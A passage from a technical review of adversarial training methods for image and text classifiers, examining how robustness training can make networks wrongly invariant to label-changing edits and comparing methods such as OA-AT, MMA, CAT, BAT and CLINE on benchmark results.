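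Chen, Dong and colleagues' theory suggests that a better diffusion model would not stop invariance attacks. They worked out how a diffusion classifier would behave if its model had the lowest possible loss on a given set of images, including the test images. This classifier would compare the input with the real images of each class, pixel by pixel, and choose the class with the closest matches. Its robust accuracy was 100%, because a slightly altered test image is still closest to its own original. But like Yang and colleagues' nearest-member classifier, it would still label an image "3" after a small edit had turned the "3" into a "5".

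The adjustment step in the Robust Diffusion Classifier also risks erasing a meaningful edit along with the harmful noise, because it can change each colour value by as much as the attacker can. An erased edit would count as a success in robust accuracy. Chen, Dong and colleagues found that larger adjustments eventually lowered robust accuracy, perhaps because they turned some images into members of another class.

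## Can training stop demanding constancy where the true label changes?

Training can relax the demand for constant predictions where the true label changes, and doing so has raised clean accuracy by as much as 12 points. But no method can reliably identify where the true label changes. Most rely on the network's own predictions, so they can't correct a network that already ignores a meaningful change. The main experiments on these methods report clean and robust accuracy but don't include invariance attacks.

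### What happens when the budget doubles

On CIFAR-10, attacks within the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 change what people see in a few per cent of images. At 16/255, Addepalli and colleagues found that some attacked images begin to look like another class, while others still look unaltered. They trained ResNet-18 networks with each budget and tested them with AutoAttack, GAMA (a strong gradient-based attack) and Square (a random search that uses no gradients). Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), used in the last two rows, extends TRADES by also training against small harmful changes to the network's parameters.

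| Training | Training budget | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 81.12% | 48.58% | 15.77% | 26.47% |
| PGD | 16/255 | 64.93% | 46.21% | 26.73% | 32.25% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53% | 49.42% | 19.27% | 27.82% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30% | 35.12% | 10.10% | 18.87% |
| TRADES with AWP | 8/255 | 80.47% | 49.87% | 19.66% | 28.51% |
| TRADES with AWP | 16/255 | 71.63% | 40.55% | 15.92% | 24.16% |

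With PGD training, the larger budget improves robustness at 16/255 but lowers clean accuracy by 16 points. TRADES does worse on every measure, including robustness at the budget used in training.

Addepalli and colleagues attribute the drop in clean accuracy to conflicting labels. In their example, an attack within 16/255 makes a frog look partly like a deer, but the training label is still "frog". A network that learns this label may misclassify real deer.

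Conflicting labels can't explain all the damage, because the way the budget grows during training also matters. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) found in *MMA Training* that PGD training on CIFAR-10 with a fixed budget of 24/255 gave 10.90% clean accuracy, close to guessing. When they raised the budget gradually from 0 to 24/255 over the first 50 passes through the data, clean accuracy was 58.36%. Both networks ended up training on the same norm balls, with the same label conflicts.

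### Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training

Addepalli and colleagues' own method, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training (OA-AT), tries to separate attacks that preserve the true label from attacks that change it. It starts from TRADES with AWP and works as follows on CIFAR-10:

1. **Rising budget.** The budget is 4/255 for the first quarter of training and then rises steadily to 16/255. Up to 12/255, OA-AT trains on all attacks in the usual way, because Addepalli and colleagues regard changes of this size as imperceptible.
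2. **Alternate batches.** Above 12/255, batches meant to contain label-preserving attacks alternate with batches meant to contain label-changing ones.
3. **Label-preserving attacks.** The attacker looks for a change δ that maximises L(θ, x + δ, y) − λ·LPIPS(x, x + δ). The LPIPS penalty discourages changes that make the image look different. Training then pulls the network's output for the attacked image towards its output for the original.
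4. **Label-changing attacks.** The attacker runs PGD with a larger budget, 24/255, to find a change δ̂. Limiting each colour value's change to the current budget gives a smaller change, δ̃. The network trains on x + δ̃, but the target is a mixture of its predictions for the original and for the more strongly altered image.

If p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for an image x, the loss for a label-changing attack is

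$$\mathrm{KL}\Big(p(x+\tilde{\delta})\;\Big\|\;\alpha\,p(x)+(1-\alpha)\,p(x+\hat{\delta})\Big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are equal. According to the paper's supplement, α falls from 1 to 0.8 as the budget rises from 12/255 to 16/255. The main text says α increases, but that would not fit the method's purpose.

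Suppose the network gives the original frog a probability of 0.9 for "frog" and 0.1 for "deer". For the version altered by up to 24/255, it gives 0.2 for "frog" and 0.8 for "deer". With α = 0.8, the target for the intermediate image is

- frog: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76;
- deer: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24.

If the network's output for the intermediate image is 0.6 for "frog" and 0.4 for "deer", the loss with the mixed target is about 0.06. It would be about 0.31 if the target were the prediction for the original image. The mixed target therefore penalises a partial move towards "deer" much less.

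However, "frog" is still the more probable label in the target. With α = 0.8, the target for "frog" is at least 0.8 times the network's probability for "frog" on the original image. If that probability is above 0.625, the target stays above one half, whatever the network predicts for the more strongly altered image. The loss then allows lower confidence but still favours the old label.

### Results and ablations

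The table compares OA-AT with AWP, the strongest earlier method in most of Addepalli and colleagues' tests. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The small budget is 8/255 (4/255 for SVHN), and the large budget is 16/255 (12/255 for SVHN). Each cell lists AWP's score first and OA-AT's second.

| Data set and network | Clean | AutoAttack, small budget | Gradient-free attacks, large budget |
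|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 80.47% / 80.24% | 49.87% / 50.88% | 27.20% / 29.56% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 85.36% / 85.32% | 56.17% / 58.04% | 30.87% / 35.31% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 62.73% / 65.73% | 29.59% / 30.35% | 14.96% / 17.15% |
| SVHN, PreActResNet-18 | 91.91% / 94.61% | 75.72% / 77.96% | 35.49% / 39.24% |
| Imagenette, ResNet-18 | 82.73% / 82.98% | 57.40% / 59.31% | 42.52% / 48.01% |

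OA-AT is more robust at both budgets on every data set, with similar or higher clean accuracy. It takes about as long to train as AWP (7 hours 16 minutes compared with 7 hours 27 minutes for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10).

Addepalli and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones matter. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Version | Clean | GAMA, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
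|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget of 16/255, no mixed target or LPIPS penalty | 71.64% | 47.59% | 25.91% | 31.75% |
| Rising budget only | 77.16% | 50.49% | 24.93% | 32.01% |
| Rising budget and mixed target | 78.47% | 50.60% | 24.05% | 31.37% |
| Rising budget and LPIPS penalty | 79.29% | 50.60% | 23.65% | 31.23% |
| Full method | 80.24% | 51.40% | 22.73% | 31.16% |

The rising budget accounts for 5.5 of the 8.6 points gained in clean accuracy, and it is unrelated to distinguishing one kind of attack from another. The mixed target and the LPIPS penalty together add the other 3.1 points. These differences are well above the variation between training runs, which was less than 0.2 points.

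At 16/255, the mixed target and LPIPS penalty lower accuracy by 2.2 points under GAMA but only 0.9 under Square. Addepalli and colleagues argue that gradient-based attacks on a robust network often change what people see, while Square's random search does not. If so, the network may have become less robust mainly to attacks that change the true label, as intended. But weaker training attacks could also explain both the higher clean accuracy and the lower robustness at 16/255.

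Results for images of different contrast are also suggestive. Addepalli and colleagues observed that a low-contrast image changes class under a smaller perturbation than a high-contrast one. OA-AT's lead over AWP under white-box attack was larger on high-contrast images, where large perturbations usually preserve the label. But the scoring treated only the original label as correct, so we can't tell from the results whether the network gave the perturbed low-contrast images their new labels.

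### Using the network's prediction as the label

The mixed target uses the network's own prediction for the strongly altered image instead of a human label. This is partly justified because Gaziv and colleagues found that robust networks can guide image changes that also alter people's answers. But the network's answer changes on those images too, so they are not invariance attacks.

Suppose an edit within 24/255 makes the frog look like a deer to people, but the network still gives "frog" a probability of 0.85. If it gave "frog" 0.9 on the original image, the target for "frog" becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.89. The loss then trains the network to keep the wrong answer, almost exactly as ordinary adversarial training would. PGD is also unlikely to find such an edit, because it searches for changes that raise the network's loss.

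OA-AT can therefore preserve a network's existing ability to detect a change of class, but it cannot create that ability where it is missing.

The label-preserving batches have a similar weakness. OA-AT computes LPIPS from the features of the network being trained, using a running average of its parameters. Addepalli and colleagues prove that a large enough LPIPS penalty keeps the attacked image in its original class. But the proof assumes that any label-changing edit would greatly alter the robust network's features, which might not be true of an excessively invariant network.

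The evaluation doesn't test whether the method works as intended on images whose true label has changed. Addepalli and colleagues say that an ideal defence would keep its answer when the true label stays the same, match people's answer when the label changes, and be free to give any answer when the image shows nothing recognisable. They drop the second aim because human labels are hard to obtain during training and evaluation, though labelling a test set once would be much easier than labelling images throughout training.

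### A separate budget for each image

Another approach is to use a smaller budget for images near a class boundary. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, replace the single budget ε with a separate one, εᵢ, for each training image:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_i} L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta,\,y_i)$$

Ideally, εᵢ would be as large as possible without letting another class into the ball. Since nobody knows that distance, Balaji and colleagues adjust εᵢ according to whether PGD can fool the network. After a warm-up with a fixed budget of 8/255, they run PGD with a slightly larger budget than the image's current one. If PGD fails, the larger budget becomes the candidate. If PGD succeeds, they try the current budget, and choose a smaller one if PGD succeeds again. The current budget then moves a tenth of the way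 towards the candidate. For example, if the current budget is 8/255 and PGD fails at 9.9/255, the budget rises to 8.19/255.

On CIFAR-10, the average budget levelled off at about 11/255, above the usual 8/255. Images with small budgets often looked ambiguous, while those with large budgets clearly belonged to one class, so the network's budgets partly match human perception.

Clean accuracy rose more on harder data sets. On CIFAR-100, a WideResNet's clean accuracy rose from 59.58% to 68.80%, while its accuracy under 1,000-step PGD fell from 25.49% to 24.36%. On ImageNet, Balaji and colleagues used ResNet-50 networks and trained the fixed-budget one at 16/255. Clean accuracy rose from 50.99% to 62.71%, and accuracy under attacks of 4/255 rose from 50.89% to 61.52%. But under attacks of 16/255, accuracy fell from 35.82% to 22.72%. These attacks tried to produce a randomly chosen wrong label,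 which is harder than producing just any wrong label.

The adjustment rule can make excessive invariance worse. Suppose a change of 6/255 is enough to make people see a deer instead of a bird, but the network still classifies every image within that distance as a bird. PGD fails to change the prediction, so the rule raises the budget above 6/255 and training reinforces the wrong label. The rule lowers the budget only when the network's prediction changes. Even a well-chosen budget would have to be the same in every direction.

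### Maximising the margin

Ding and colleagues' method, max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, also treats each image separately. The margin, d, is the size of the smallest change that makes the network misclassify the image. If the network already classifies the image correctly, training tries to increase d until it reaches a chosen limit:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{\text{correct}}\max\big(0,\;d_{\max}-d_\theta(x_i,y_i)\big)\;+\;\beta\sum_{\text{wrong}}L(\theta,x_j,y_j)$$

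With a limit of 32/255, an image with a margin of 10/255 adds 22/255 to the first sum. Misclassified images contribute only their ordinary loss. Ding and colleagues show that lowering the loss at the nearest successful attack can increase the margin. They find this attack approximately by running PGD and then searching along the direction it returns.

Fixed-budget training can leave some images with almost no margin. In an ℓ2 experiment on CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues found that 37.8% of 500 training images had margins below 0.05 after fixed-budget training, compared with 20.4% after MMA training.

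MMA is also less sensitive to its limit than PGD training is to its budget. With a limit of 32/255, MMA's clean accuracy was 84.36%, while PGD training with a budget of 16/255 reached 68.86%. But a margin of 32/255 is not always desirable. Addepalli and colleagues found that changes of this size often alter the true label. MMA measures the margin to the network's class boundary, which may be far from where people see the class change.

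### Softer labels

The objective can also require less confidence as the perturbation grows. The survey by Zhao and colleagues lists several ways to modify the labels in adversarial training, including smoothing and interpolation. Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *CAT*, combine softer labels with a separate budget for each image. They argue that an image on the boundary between two classes should get a probability of 0.5 for each. In customised adversarial training (CAT), the label for an image with budget εᵢ is

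$$\tilde{y}_i=(1-c\,\varepsilon_i)\,y_i+c\,\varepsilon_i\,u$$

where yᵢ gives all the probability to the original class and u is a random set of class probabilities. Cheng and colleagues set c to 10. At the maximum budget of 8/255, the original class therefore keeps about 69% of the probability, plus a random share that averages another 3%.

This label allows for uncertainty but doesn't show which other class is becoming more likely. For the frog that begins to look like a deer, CAT gives "deer" no more probability on average than "truck". OA-AT's mixed target gives the extra probability to "deer" if the network recognises the deer in the more strongly altered image.

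The table shows CIFAR-10 results for the three methods. Each cell gives the result for fixed-budget PGD training first, then the result for the new method. The Carlini–Wagner attack compares the logit for the correct class with the highest logit for any other class.

| Method | Clean | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance-adaptive | 86.85% / 91.34% | 44.84% / 46.54% | PGD, 1,000 steps |
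| MMA, limit of 32/255 | 85.14% / 84.36% | 46.47% / 47.18% | PGD, including attacks made on other networks |
| CAT, cross-entropy loss | 87.30% / 93.48% | 50.73% / 61.88% | Carlini–Wagner |
| CAT, mixed loss | 87.30% / 89.61% | 50.73% / 71.67% | Carlini–Wagner |

Elsewhere in their paper, Balaji and colleagues give the instance-adaptive network's clean accuracy as 90.67%. Its accuracy under attacks made on a separately trained copy also fell, from 62.77% to 58.20%.

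CAT's robustness scores need more caution. The cross-entropy version scored 73.38% under PGD but 61.88% under Carlini–Wagner, so PGD failed to find many adversarial examples. Cheng and colleagues did not test CAT with AutoAttack, under which Bartoldson and colleagues' record-setting network scored 73.71%. Cheng and colleagues' introduction also pairs the cross-entropy version's clean accuracy with the mixed version's Carlini–Wagner score, although no single network achieved both.

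MMA's measured robustness also depends on the attack used to test it. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists an MMA network with 85.50% clean accuracy but 37.20% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. This network may differ from the one tested with PGD, but the gap between their robust accuracies is large enough to cast doubt on scores that rely on PGD.

### Replacing the norm ball

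Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, remove the budget altogether. They let the attacker move a training image x anywhere within its Voronoi cell, which contains all the points that are at least as close to x as to any other training image:

$$\mathrm{Vor}(x)=\big\{x' : \|x-x'\|\le\|z-x'\|\ \text{for every other training image } z\big\}$$

Training minimises the highest loss in this cell. Cells are smaller where training images of different classes are close together, and cells of different classes can overlap only at their boundaries. In practice, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare x' only with the ten nearest training images from each of the other classes, and stop the attack when the next step would leave the cell.

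On MNIST, the Voronoi network was about as robust as Mądry and colleagues' network for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. At 0.4, it kept the original label on 76.3% of images, compared with 2.6% for Mądry and colleagues' network, which was trained only for changes of up to 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the two methods had the same average robustness over a range of budgets, but the Voronoi network had lower clean accuracy. The tests used FGSM and a basic iterative version of it, which are weaker than the attacks now in common use.

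The high score at 0.4 suggests vulnerability to invariance attacks. Tramèr and colleagues altered digits by hand within this budget, and people gave 88% of the altered digits a new label. A network that kept its answer throughout the ball around 76.3% of the original digits would be wrong on at least 64% of the altered images.

Training within Voronoi cells can still require a constant prediction where the true label changes, because the cells' boundaries depend on which images happen to be in the training set. Yang and colleagues' measurements imply that an ℓ∞ change of up to 0.368 can't leave any MNIST training image closer to a training image of another class than to its original. The attacker can therefore make every label-changing edit in the usual 0.3 ball, and some larger ones, without leaving the cell.

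*Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* (2020) uses Voronoi cells to evaluate networks instead of training them. Its attacker must stay within both the norm ball and the original image's cell, but these constraints don't rule out a change of class inside that cell.

Perceptual adversarial training, which Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi introduced in 2021, keeps a budget but measures it with LPIPS:

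$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x')\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x',y)\right]$$

A perfectly aligned distance is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. How well LPIPS matches human judgement depends on the network that supplies its features. Addepalli and colleagues found that LPIPS based on AlexNet, which earlier perceptual work had used, could not separate label-preserving attacks from label-changing ones, but LPIPS based on an adversarially trained network separated them effectively.

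Even in this comparison, Addepalli and colleagues treated attacks on a robust network as label-changing and attacks on an ordinary network as label-preserving, rather than using human labels for each image. Perceptual training also does not guarantee robustness to unfamiliar attacks. In Croce and Hein's tests, a perceptually trained network did worse than one trained on two norms.

### Training the output to change

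The most direct solution is to require the network's output to change when the true label changes. Pang and colleagues proposed this in 2022 with their self-consistent robust error, SCORE. They replace invariance, where the output stays constant in the ball, with local equivariance, where it changes in step with the true class probabilities, p*:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{x'\in B(x)} D\big(p^{*}(x'),\,p_\theta(x')\big)\right]$$

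Here D is a distance between two sets of probabilities. For the frog that becomes a deer, the correct output changes from "frog" to "deer", and a network that keeps outputting "frog" has a high error.

The difficulty is that p*(x') is unknown for an altered image. If D obeys the triangle inequality, then

$$D\big(p^{*}(x'),p_\theta(x')\big)\;\le\;D\big(p^{*}(x),p_\theta(x')\big)+D\big(p^{*}(x),p^{*}(x')\big)$$

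The last term is the change in the true probabilities, which training can't affect. Training can lower the bound only by reducing the other term, which compares the network's output with the original label throughout the ball. So although SCORE defines the right goal, minimising this bound again trains the network to keep the original label even where the true label changes. When the true label has changed completely, the last term is large and the bound gives little information about whether the network's answer is correct.

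Helper-based adversarial training (HAT), which Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli presented in 2022, explicitly trains the network to change its answer. They argue that adversarial training pushes class boundaries further than necessary in some directions. HAT therefore takes an adversarial perturbation r, doubles it, and assigns a different label to the resulting "helper" image. The added term in the loss is

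$$\gamma\,L(\theta,\,x+2r,\,\tilde{y})$$

where ỹ is the label that an ordinarily trained network gives to x + r. If r has a size of 8/255, the network learns to keep its answer at 8/255 but change it at 16/255. This limits how far the invariance spreads beyond the trained ball. But ỹ comes from a network that is easy to fool, so the helper image may still look like its original class to people. In that case, HAT trains the network to make a sensitivity error outside the budget.

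Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, use helper examples that add little to the computation needed to generate attacks. They report that adding these examples to existing methods raises clean accuracy without reducing robust accuracy.

### A recent successor

Robust Alignment Adversarial Training (RAAT), a 2026 method by Wang, Ye and colleagues, also uses a small fixed budget for images near the network's class boundary. They based this choice on a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, in which they identified images that the network classified correctly but that an attack of just 0.8/255 could make it misclassify. Reducing the training perturbations for these images hardly affected robustness and could improve clean accuracy, whereas reducing them for the other images greatly lowered robustness.

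RAAT also adds a consistency term. It makes two randomly varied copies of an image, u and v, and attacks both to get u' and v'. The network's prediction for a blend of the attacked copies should match the same blend of its predictions for the unattacked ones:

$$L\big(p(\lambda u'+(1-\lambda)v'),\;\lambda p(u)+(1-\lambda)p(v)\big)$$

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, RAAT had higher accuracy than PGD training, both on clean images (83.69% versus 82.92%) and under AutoAttack (47.94% versus 46.74%). The next table gives CIFAR-100 results. The OA-AT scores come from Addepalli and colleagues and the rest from Wang and colleagues, so training details differ.

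| Training on CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 56.56% | 25.02% |
| MMA | 60.60% | 18.40% |
| HAT | 59.19% | 23.75% |
| RAAT | 58.53% | 25.65% |
| OA-AT | 61.70% | 26.77% |

Wang and colleagues report that RAAT has the best trade-off among the methods they compared, but they leave OA-AT, which scores higher on both measures, out of their main comparisons. Part of OA-AT's lead may come from its extra image variations and label smoothing, which plain RAAT does not use.

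RAAT's stated aim is to let a network's internal representation change with the input while its predicted label stays the same. An invariance attack can meet this condition. For example, one edit turned a goose into a terrier and changed the network's logits but not its predicted label.

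## What works for text and language models?

Text classifiers do better when trained on both label-preserving and label-changing edits. With BERT, a language model, this cut the success rate of an invariance attack from 57% to 34% without changing clean accuracy, but it protected much less against sensitivity attacks than training on label-preserving edits alone. A similar mix of edits has improved the reward models used to train chatbots. But most studies of altered maths problems and riddles only measure how often large language models fail to account for a change, and don't train the models to respond to it.

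### Synonyms and antonyms

Ten people had to label each of Rauter and colleagues' altered MNIST digits. Label-changing examples take much less work to produce for text, because a program can look up related words in a dictionary. Replacing a word with a synonym usually preserves the label, while using an antonym often changes it.

Chen and colleagues built both attacks this way for *Balanced Adversarial Training*. One of their tasks is natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In one example, the premise is "But employers are still driving, and that's all that counts", and the hypothesis is "Employers have continued to operate motor vehicles, and that's all that matters".

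| Version | Words that change | BERT's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | entailment, 99.3% |
| Sensitivity attack | "employers" to "employer" in the premise, "continued" to "incessant" in the hypothesis | neutral, 94.7% |
| Invariance attack | "Employers" to "employee" in the hypothesis | entailment, 99.5% |

The premise does not mention employees, so "entailment" is the wrong label for the last version. The synonym attack is crude, since "have incessant to operate" isn't grammatical, but a reader can probably still work out the meaning.

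The synonym attack may replace any number of words with others whose GloVe vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) are close to the originals'. The antonym attack may replace only one word, with an antonym from WordNet, a database of word relations. Both attacks rank the words by their importance to the model's answer, and each replacement must be the same part of speech as the original word.

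### Training on synonyms alone

SAFER, a method by Ye and others, randomly replaces words with synonyms throughout training and keeps the original label. Chen and colleagues used it to train BERT and the similar model RoBERTa on MNLI, a collection of premise–hypothesis pairs from many genres.

Over 15 passes through the data, the synonym attack's success rate on BERT fell from 36% to 11%, but the antonym attack's rose from 56% to 63%. On RoBERTa, synonym success fell from 31% to 10% and antonym success rose from 56% to 67%. Clean accuracy kept rising during this training, so it did not reveal the problem. Training with smaller batches strengthened both effects, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the model was overfitting to the synonym examples.

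They attribute the trade-off to distance-oracle misalignment, as Tramèr and colleagues did for images. Replacing several words with synonyms can move a sentence further in the model's internal representation than replacing one word with an antonym, even though only the antonym changes the sentence's label.

### Balanced Adversarial Training

Balanced Adversarial Training (BAT) adds a contrastive loss to ordinary training. For each input x with label y, it makes a synonym version, x_s, and an antonym version, x_a. Let d be the distance between two representations, which is based on cosine similarity and runs from 0 to 1. The pairwise version of the loss treats the two edits separately:

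$$L_{\mathrm{pair}} = -\log f(y\mid x) + \alpha\, d(x,x_s) + \beta\,\max\big(0,\; m-d(x,x_a)\big)$$

The triplet version compares them:

$$L_{\mathrm{triplet}} = -\log f(y\mid x) + \lambda\,\max\big(0,\; d(x,x_s)+m-d(x,x_a)\big)$$

−log f(y | x) is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which the paper prints without its minus sign. α, β and λ weight the contrastive terms, and m is the margin. Both losses pull the synonym version towards the original and push the antonym version away from it. The label-changing edit is therefore the negative example, whereas in Ovalle and colleagues' image triplets it is the positive example.

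Chen and colleagues got the best results with a margin near 1. Since d can't exceed 1, a margin of exactly 1 makes the triplet term equal to the pairwise terms when α = β = λ. If both versions used that margin, any difference between their results comes from the weights and chance, not from comparing the two edits directly.

BAT saves computation by picking edits at random, as SAFER does, instead of searching for the ones that fool the model. The antonym version also doesn't need to be labeled, because the loss only assumes that its label differs from the original's.

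The table gives the results for BERT on MNLI. A2T is a more traditional form of adversarial training for text, with synonym substitutions.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Antonym attack success | Synonym attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.01% | 57.48% | 36.63% |
| A2T | 84.44% | 56.51% | 21.67% |
| SAFER | 83.81% | 63.33% | 10.61% |
| BAT, pairwise | 84.03% | 35.47% | 26.70% |
| BAT, triplet | 84.66% | 34.25% | 25.70% |

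Clean accuracy barely changes, but BAT protects less against synonym attacks than SAFER and A2T do. SAFER lowers the synonym attack's success rate by 26 points, while triplet BAT lowers it by 11.

BAT still looks best if the attacker can choose the attack. The more successful of the two attacks works 34% of the time against triplet BAT, compared with 57% against both normal training and A2T, and 63% against SAFER. This comparison is rough because the antonym attack skips pairs labeled "neutral", since swapping in an antonym may not change that label.

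On Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a model decides whether two questions are duplicates. The antonym attack targets only the duplicates.

| Training on QQP | BERT: clean | BERT: antonym | BERT: synonym | RoBERTa: clean | RoBERTa: antonym | RoBERTa: synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.78% | 44.94% | 21.16% | 91.18% | 40.52% | 18.9% |
| A2T | 90.70% | 36.27% | 14.71% | 91.14% | 42.42% | 13.04% |
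| SAFER | 90.85% | 50.10% | 4.83% | 91.26% | 46.07% | 4.87% |
| BAT, pairwise | 90.31% | 22.46% | 16.00% | 90.19% | 15.29% | 16.58% |
| BAT, triplet | 90.82% | 16.24% | 15.73% | 91.04% | 13.02% | 16.89% |

Triplet BAT cuts the success rate of antonym attacks by about two thirds on both BERT and RoBERTa. But it reduces the success rate of synonym attacks only a third as much as SAFER does on BERT, and about a seventh as much on RoBERTa. Results on two other sentence-pair data sets, MRPC and SNLI, follow the same pattern. On SNLI, for example, triplet BAT lowered antonym success on BERT from 69.90% to 44.19% and synonym success from 27.46% to 15.49%, while SAFER lowered synonym success to 4.21%.

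These scores differ from oracle accuracy because the antonym attack fails whenever the model's answer changes, even if the new answer is also wrong. That can happen on MNLI, which has three labels, but not on QQP, which has two. The training and test antonyms also both come from WordNet, so a model could score well by learning to spot those antonyms without becoming more responsive to other changes of meaning.

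### Exceptions to the trade-off

SAFER raised the success rate of antonym attacks in every comparison, but A2T did not. On MNLI, A2T changed the rate by at most one point. On QQP, it lowered the rate by 8.7 points for BERT and raised it by 1.9 for RoBERTa. A2T protects less against synonym attacks than SAFER does, so its training may be too mild to raise antonym success much. Chen and colleagues also don't report standard deviations for A2T, as they do for most of the other methods.

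The trade-off also depends on which label-changing edit the attack uses. Chen and colleagues tested adding or removing a negation, such as changing "I can do it" to "I can't do it". As SAFER training made synonym attacks succeed less often, negation attacks succeeded more often on QQP, but they found no significant trade-off on MNLI. They did not report negation attacks on models trained with BAT, which would have shown whether its benefit extends beyond antonyms.

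The paper left out a third task, detecting toxic comments, because there was no trade-off to study. Adding toxic words fooled the available models almost every time.

### Antonyms that don't change the label

Some antonym edits don't change the label. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a premise suggests going out to have fun because the weather is great. Changing "great" to "bad" makes the premise odd, but it still implies the hypothesis that "we should have some outdoor activities". Synonym edits can also fail by changing the meaning, as when "the human race" becomes "the human competition".

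Chen and colleagues limited the problem by choosing tasks with pairs of sentences, where an antonym in one sentence is likely to break its relationship with the other. They found that antonyms change the meaning most of the time, but they don't give an error rate.

Without knowing how many antonym edits leave the correct answer unchanged, we don't know what score a perfect model would get. If 15% of them do, a perfect model keeps its answer on those, and the attack's measured success rate is 15%. RoBERTa's 13.02% on QQP would then be too low, which would suggest that the model had become too quick to change its answer. The attack may also favour such edits, because it searches for substitutions that leave the model's answer unchanged.

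Wrong labels also affect training. When an antonym leaves the label unchanged, BAT pushes apart two inputs that have the same label. This could make the model more vulnerable to sensitivity attacks, but the synonym attack might not find the new errors.

### Edits written by people

Human editors make fewer of these mistakes but cost more. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. Other workers rewrote premises and hypotheses. Rewriting a review took about five minutes, and the whole study cost $10,778.

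Training on both versions teaches a classifier which words matter. In the original reviews, "horror" correlates with negative sentiment and "romantic" with positive sentiment. Editors leave these words unchanged, so in the combined data the words appear with both labels and no longer predict either.

| BERT trained on | Original reviews | Rewritten reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 87.4% | 82.2% |
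| 1,700 rewritten | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 3,400 original | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 of each | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 19,000 original | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 original and 1,700 rewritten | 93.2% | 93.9% |

In a training set of 3,400 reviews, replacing half of the originals with rewritten ones lowers the score on original reviews by 1.7 points and raises it on rewritten ones by 9. Adding 1,700 rewritten reviews to 19,000 originals causes no such drop.

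The gains were larger on natural language inference. BERT trained on 500,000 original pairs correctly classified 54.3% of the pairs with rewritten premises. BERT trained on only 8,300 pairs, most of them rewritten, correctly classified 64.6%. However, its accuracy on original pairs was 73.5%, compared with 77.8% for BERT trained on 8,300 original pairs.

Part of the gain on reviews could come from the model learning the editors' habits. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell original reviews from rewritten ones, and it was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

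*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) identifies a further weakness. Suppose features r₁ and r₂ both define the label, while s is only correlated with it. If an editor flips the label by changing only r₁, the two texts have opposite labels but the same r₂ and s, so r₂ looks as useless as s in these pairs. A model trained on them may learn to ignore r₂, which would make it more vulnerable to invariance attacks that change r₂. This is likely when editors rely on a few simple patterns. BAT's automated antonym substitution is one such pattern, so BAT may have the same weakness.

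### CLINE and reading comprehension

Human edits also test the trade-off better, because people have checked the new labels. In *CLINE*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2021) tested FreeLB, a form of adversarial training that perturbs the numerical vectors representing words. The table shows accuracy on film reviews (IMDB) and premise–hypothesis pairs (SNLI) before and after FreeLB.

| Model and data | Text under synonym attack | Text edited to change the label |
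|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 88.7% → 91.9% | 89.8% → 87.7% |
| BERT, SNLI | 48.6% → 56.1% | 73.0% → 71.4% |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 93.9% → 95.2% | 93.0% → 92.6% |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 55.1% → 58.1% | 75.2% → 74.6% |

Accuracy on label-changing edits fell in all four comparisons, but by at most 2.1 points, or about ten reviews on a test set the size of Kaushik and colleagues' (488 reviews).

Their own method, CLINE, trains on both kinds of edit before the model learns any particular task, so it needs no labels. It replaces about 40% of a sentence's words with synonyms and similar words to make one version, and about 20% with antonyms and random words to make another. The contrastive part of its loss is

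$$L_{\mathrm{cts}} = -\log\frac{e^{h\cdot h_s}}{e^{h\cdot h_s}+e^{h\cdot h_a}}$$

where h, h_s and h_a are the representations of the original sentence, the synonym version and the antonym version. If h·h_s is 2 and h·h_a is 1, the loss is 0.31. If both are 2, the model isn't separating the two versions at all, and the loss is 0.69. Two further terms train the model to fill in hidden words and to detect which words have been replaced.

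CLINE was on average 1.6 points more accurate than RoBERTa on four sets of label-changing edits and about half a point more accurate on four sets of synonym attacks. Both gains are small, and two choices in the evaluation make them uncertain. Wang and colleagues picked each model's learning rate by its score on the label-changing test set, which tends to inflate that score. They also used fixed synonym attacks instead of attacking CLINE directly.

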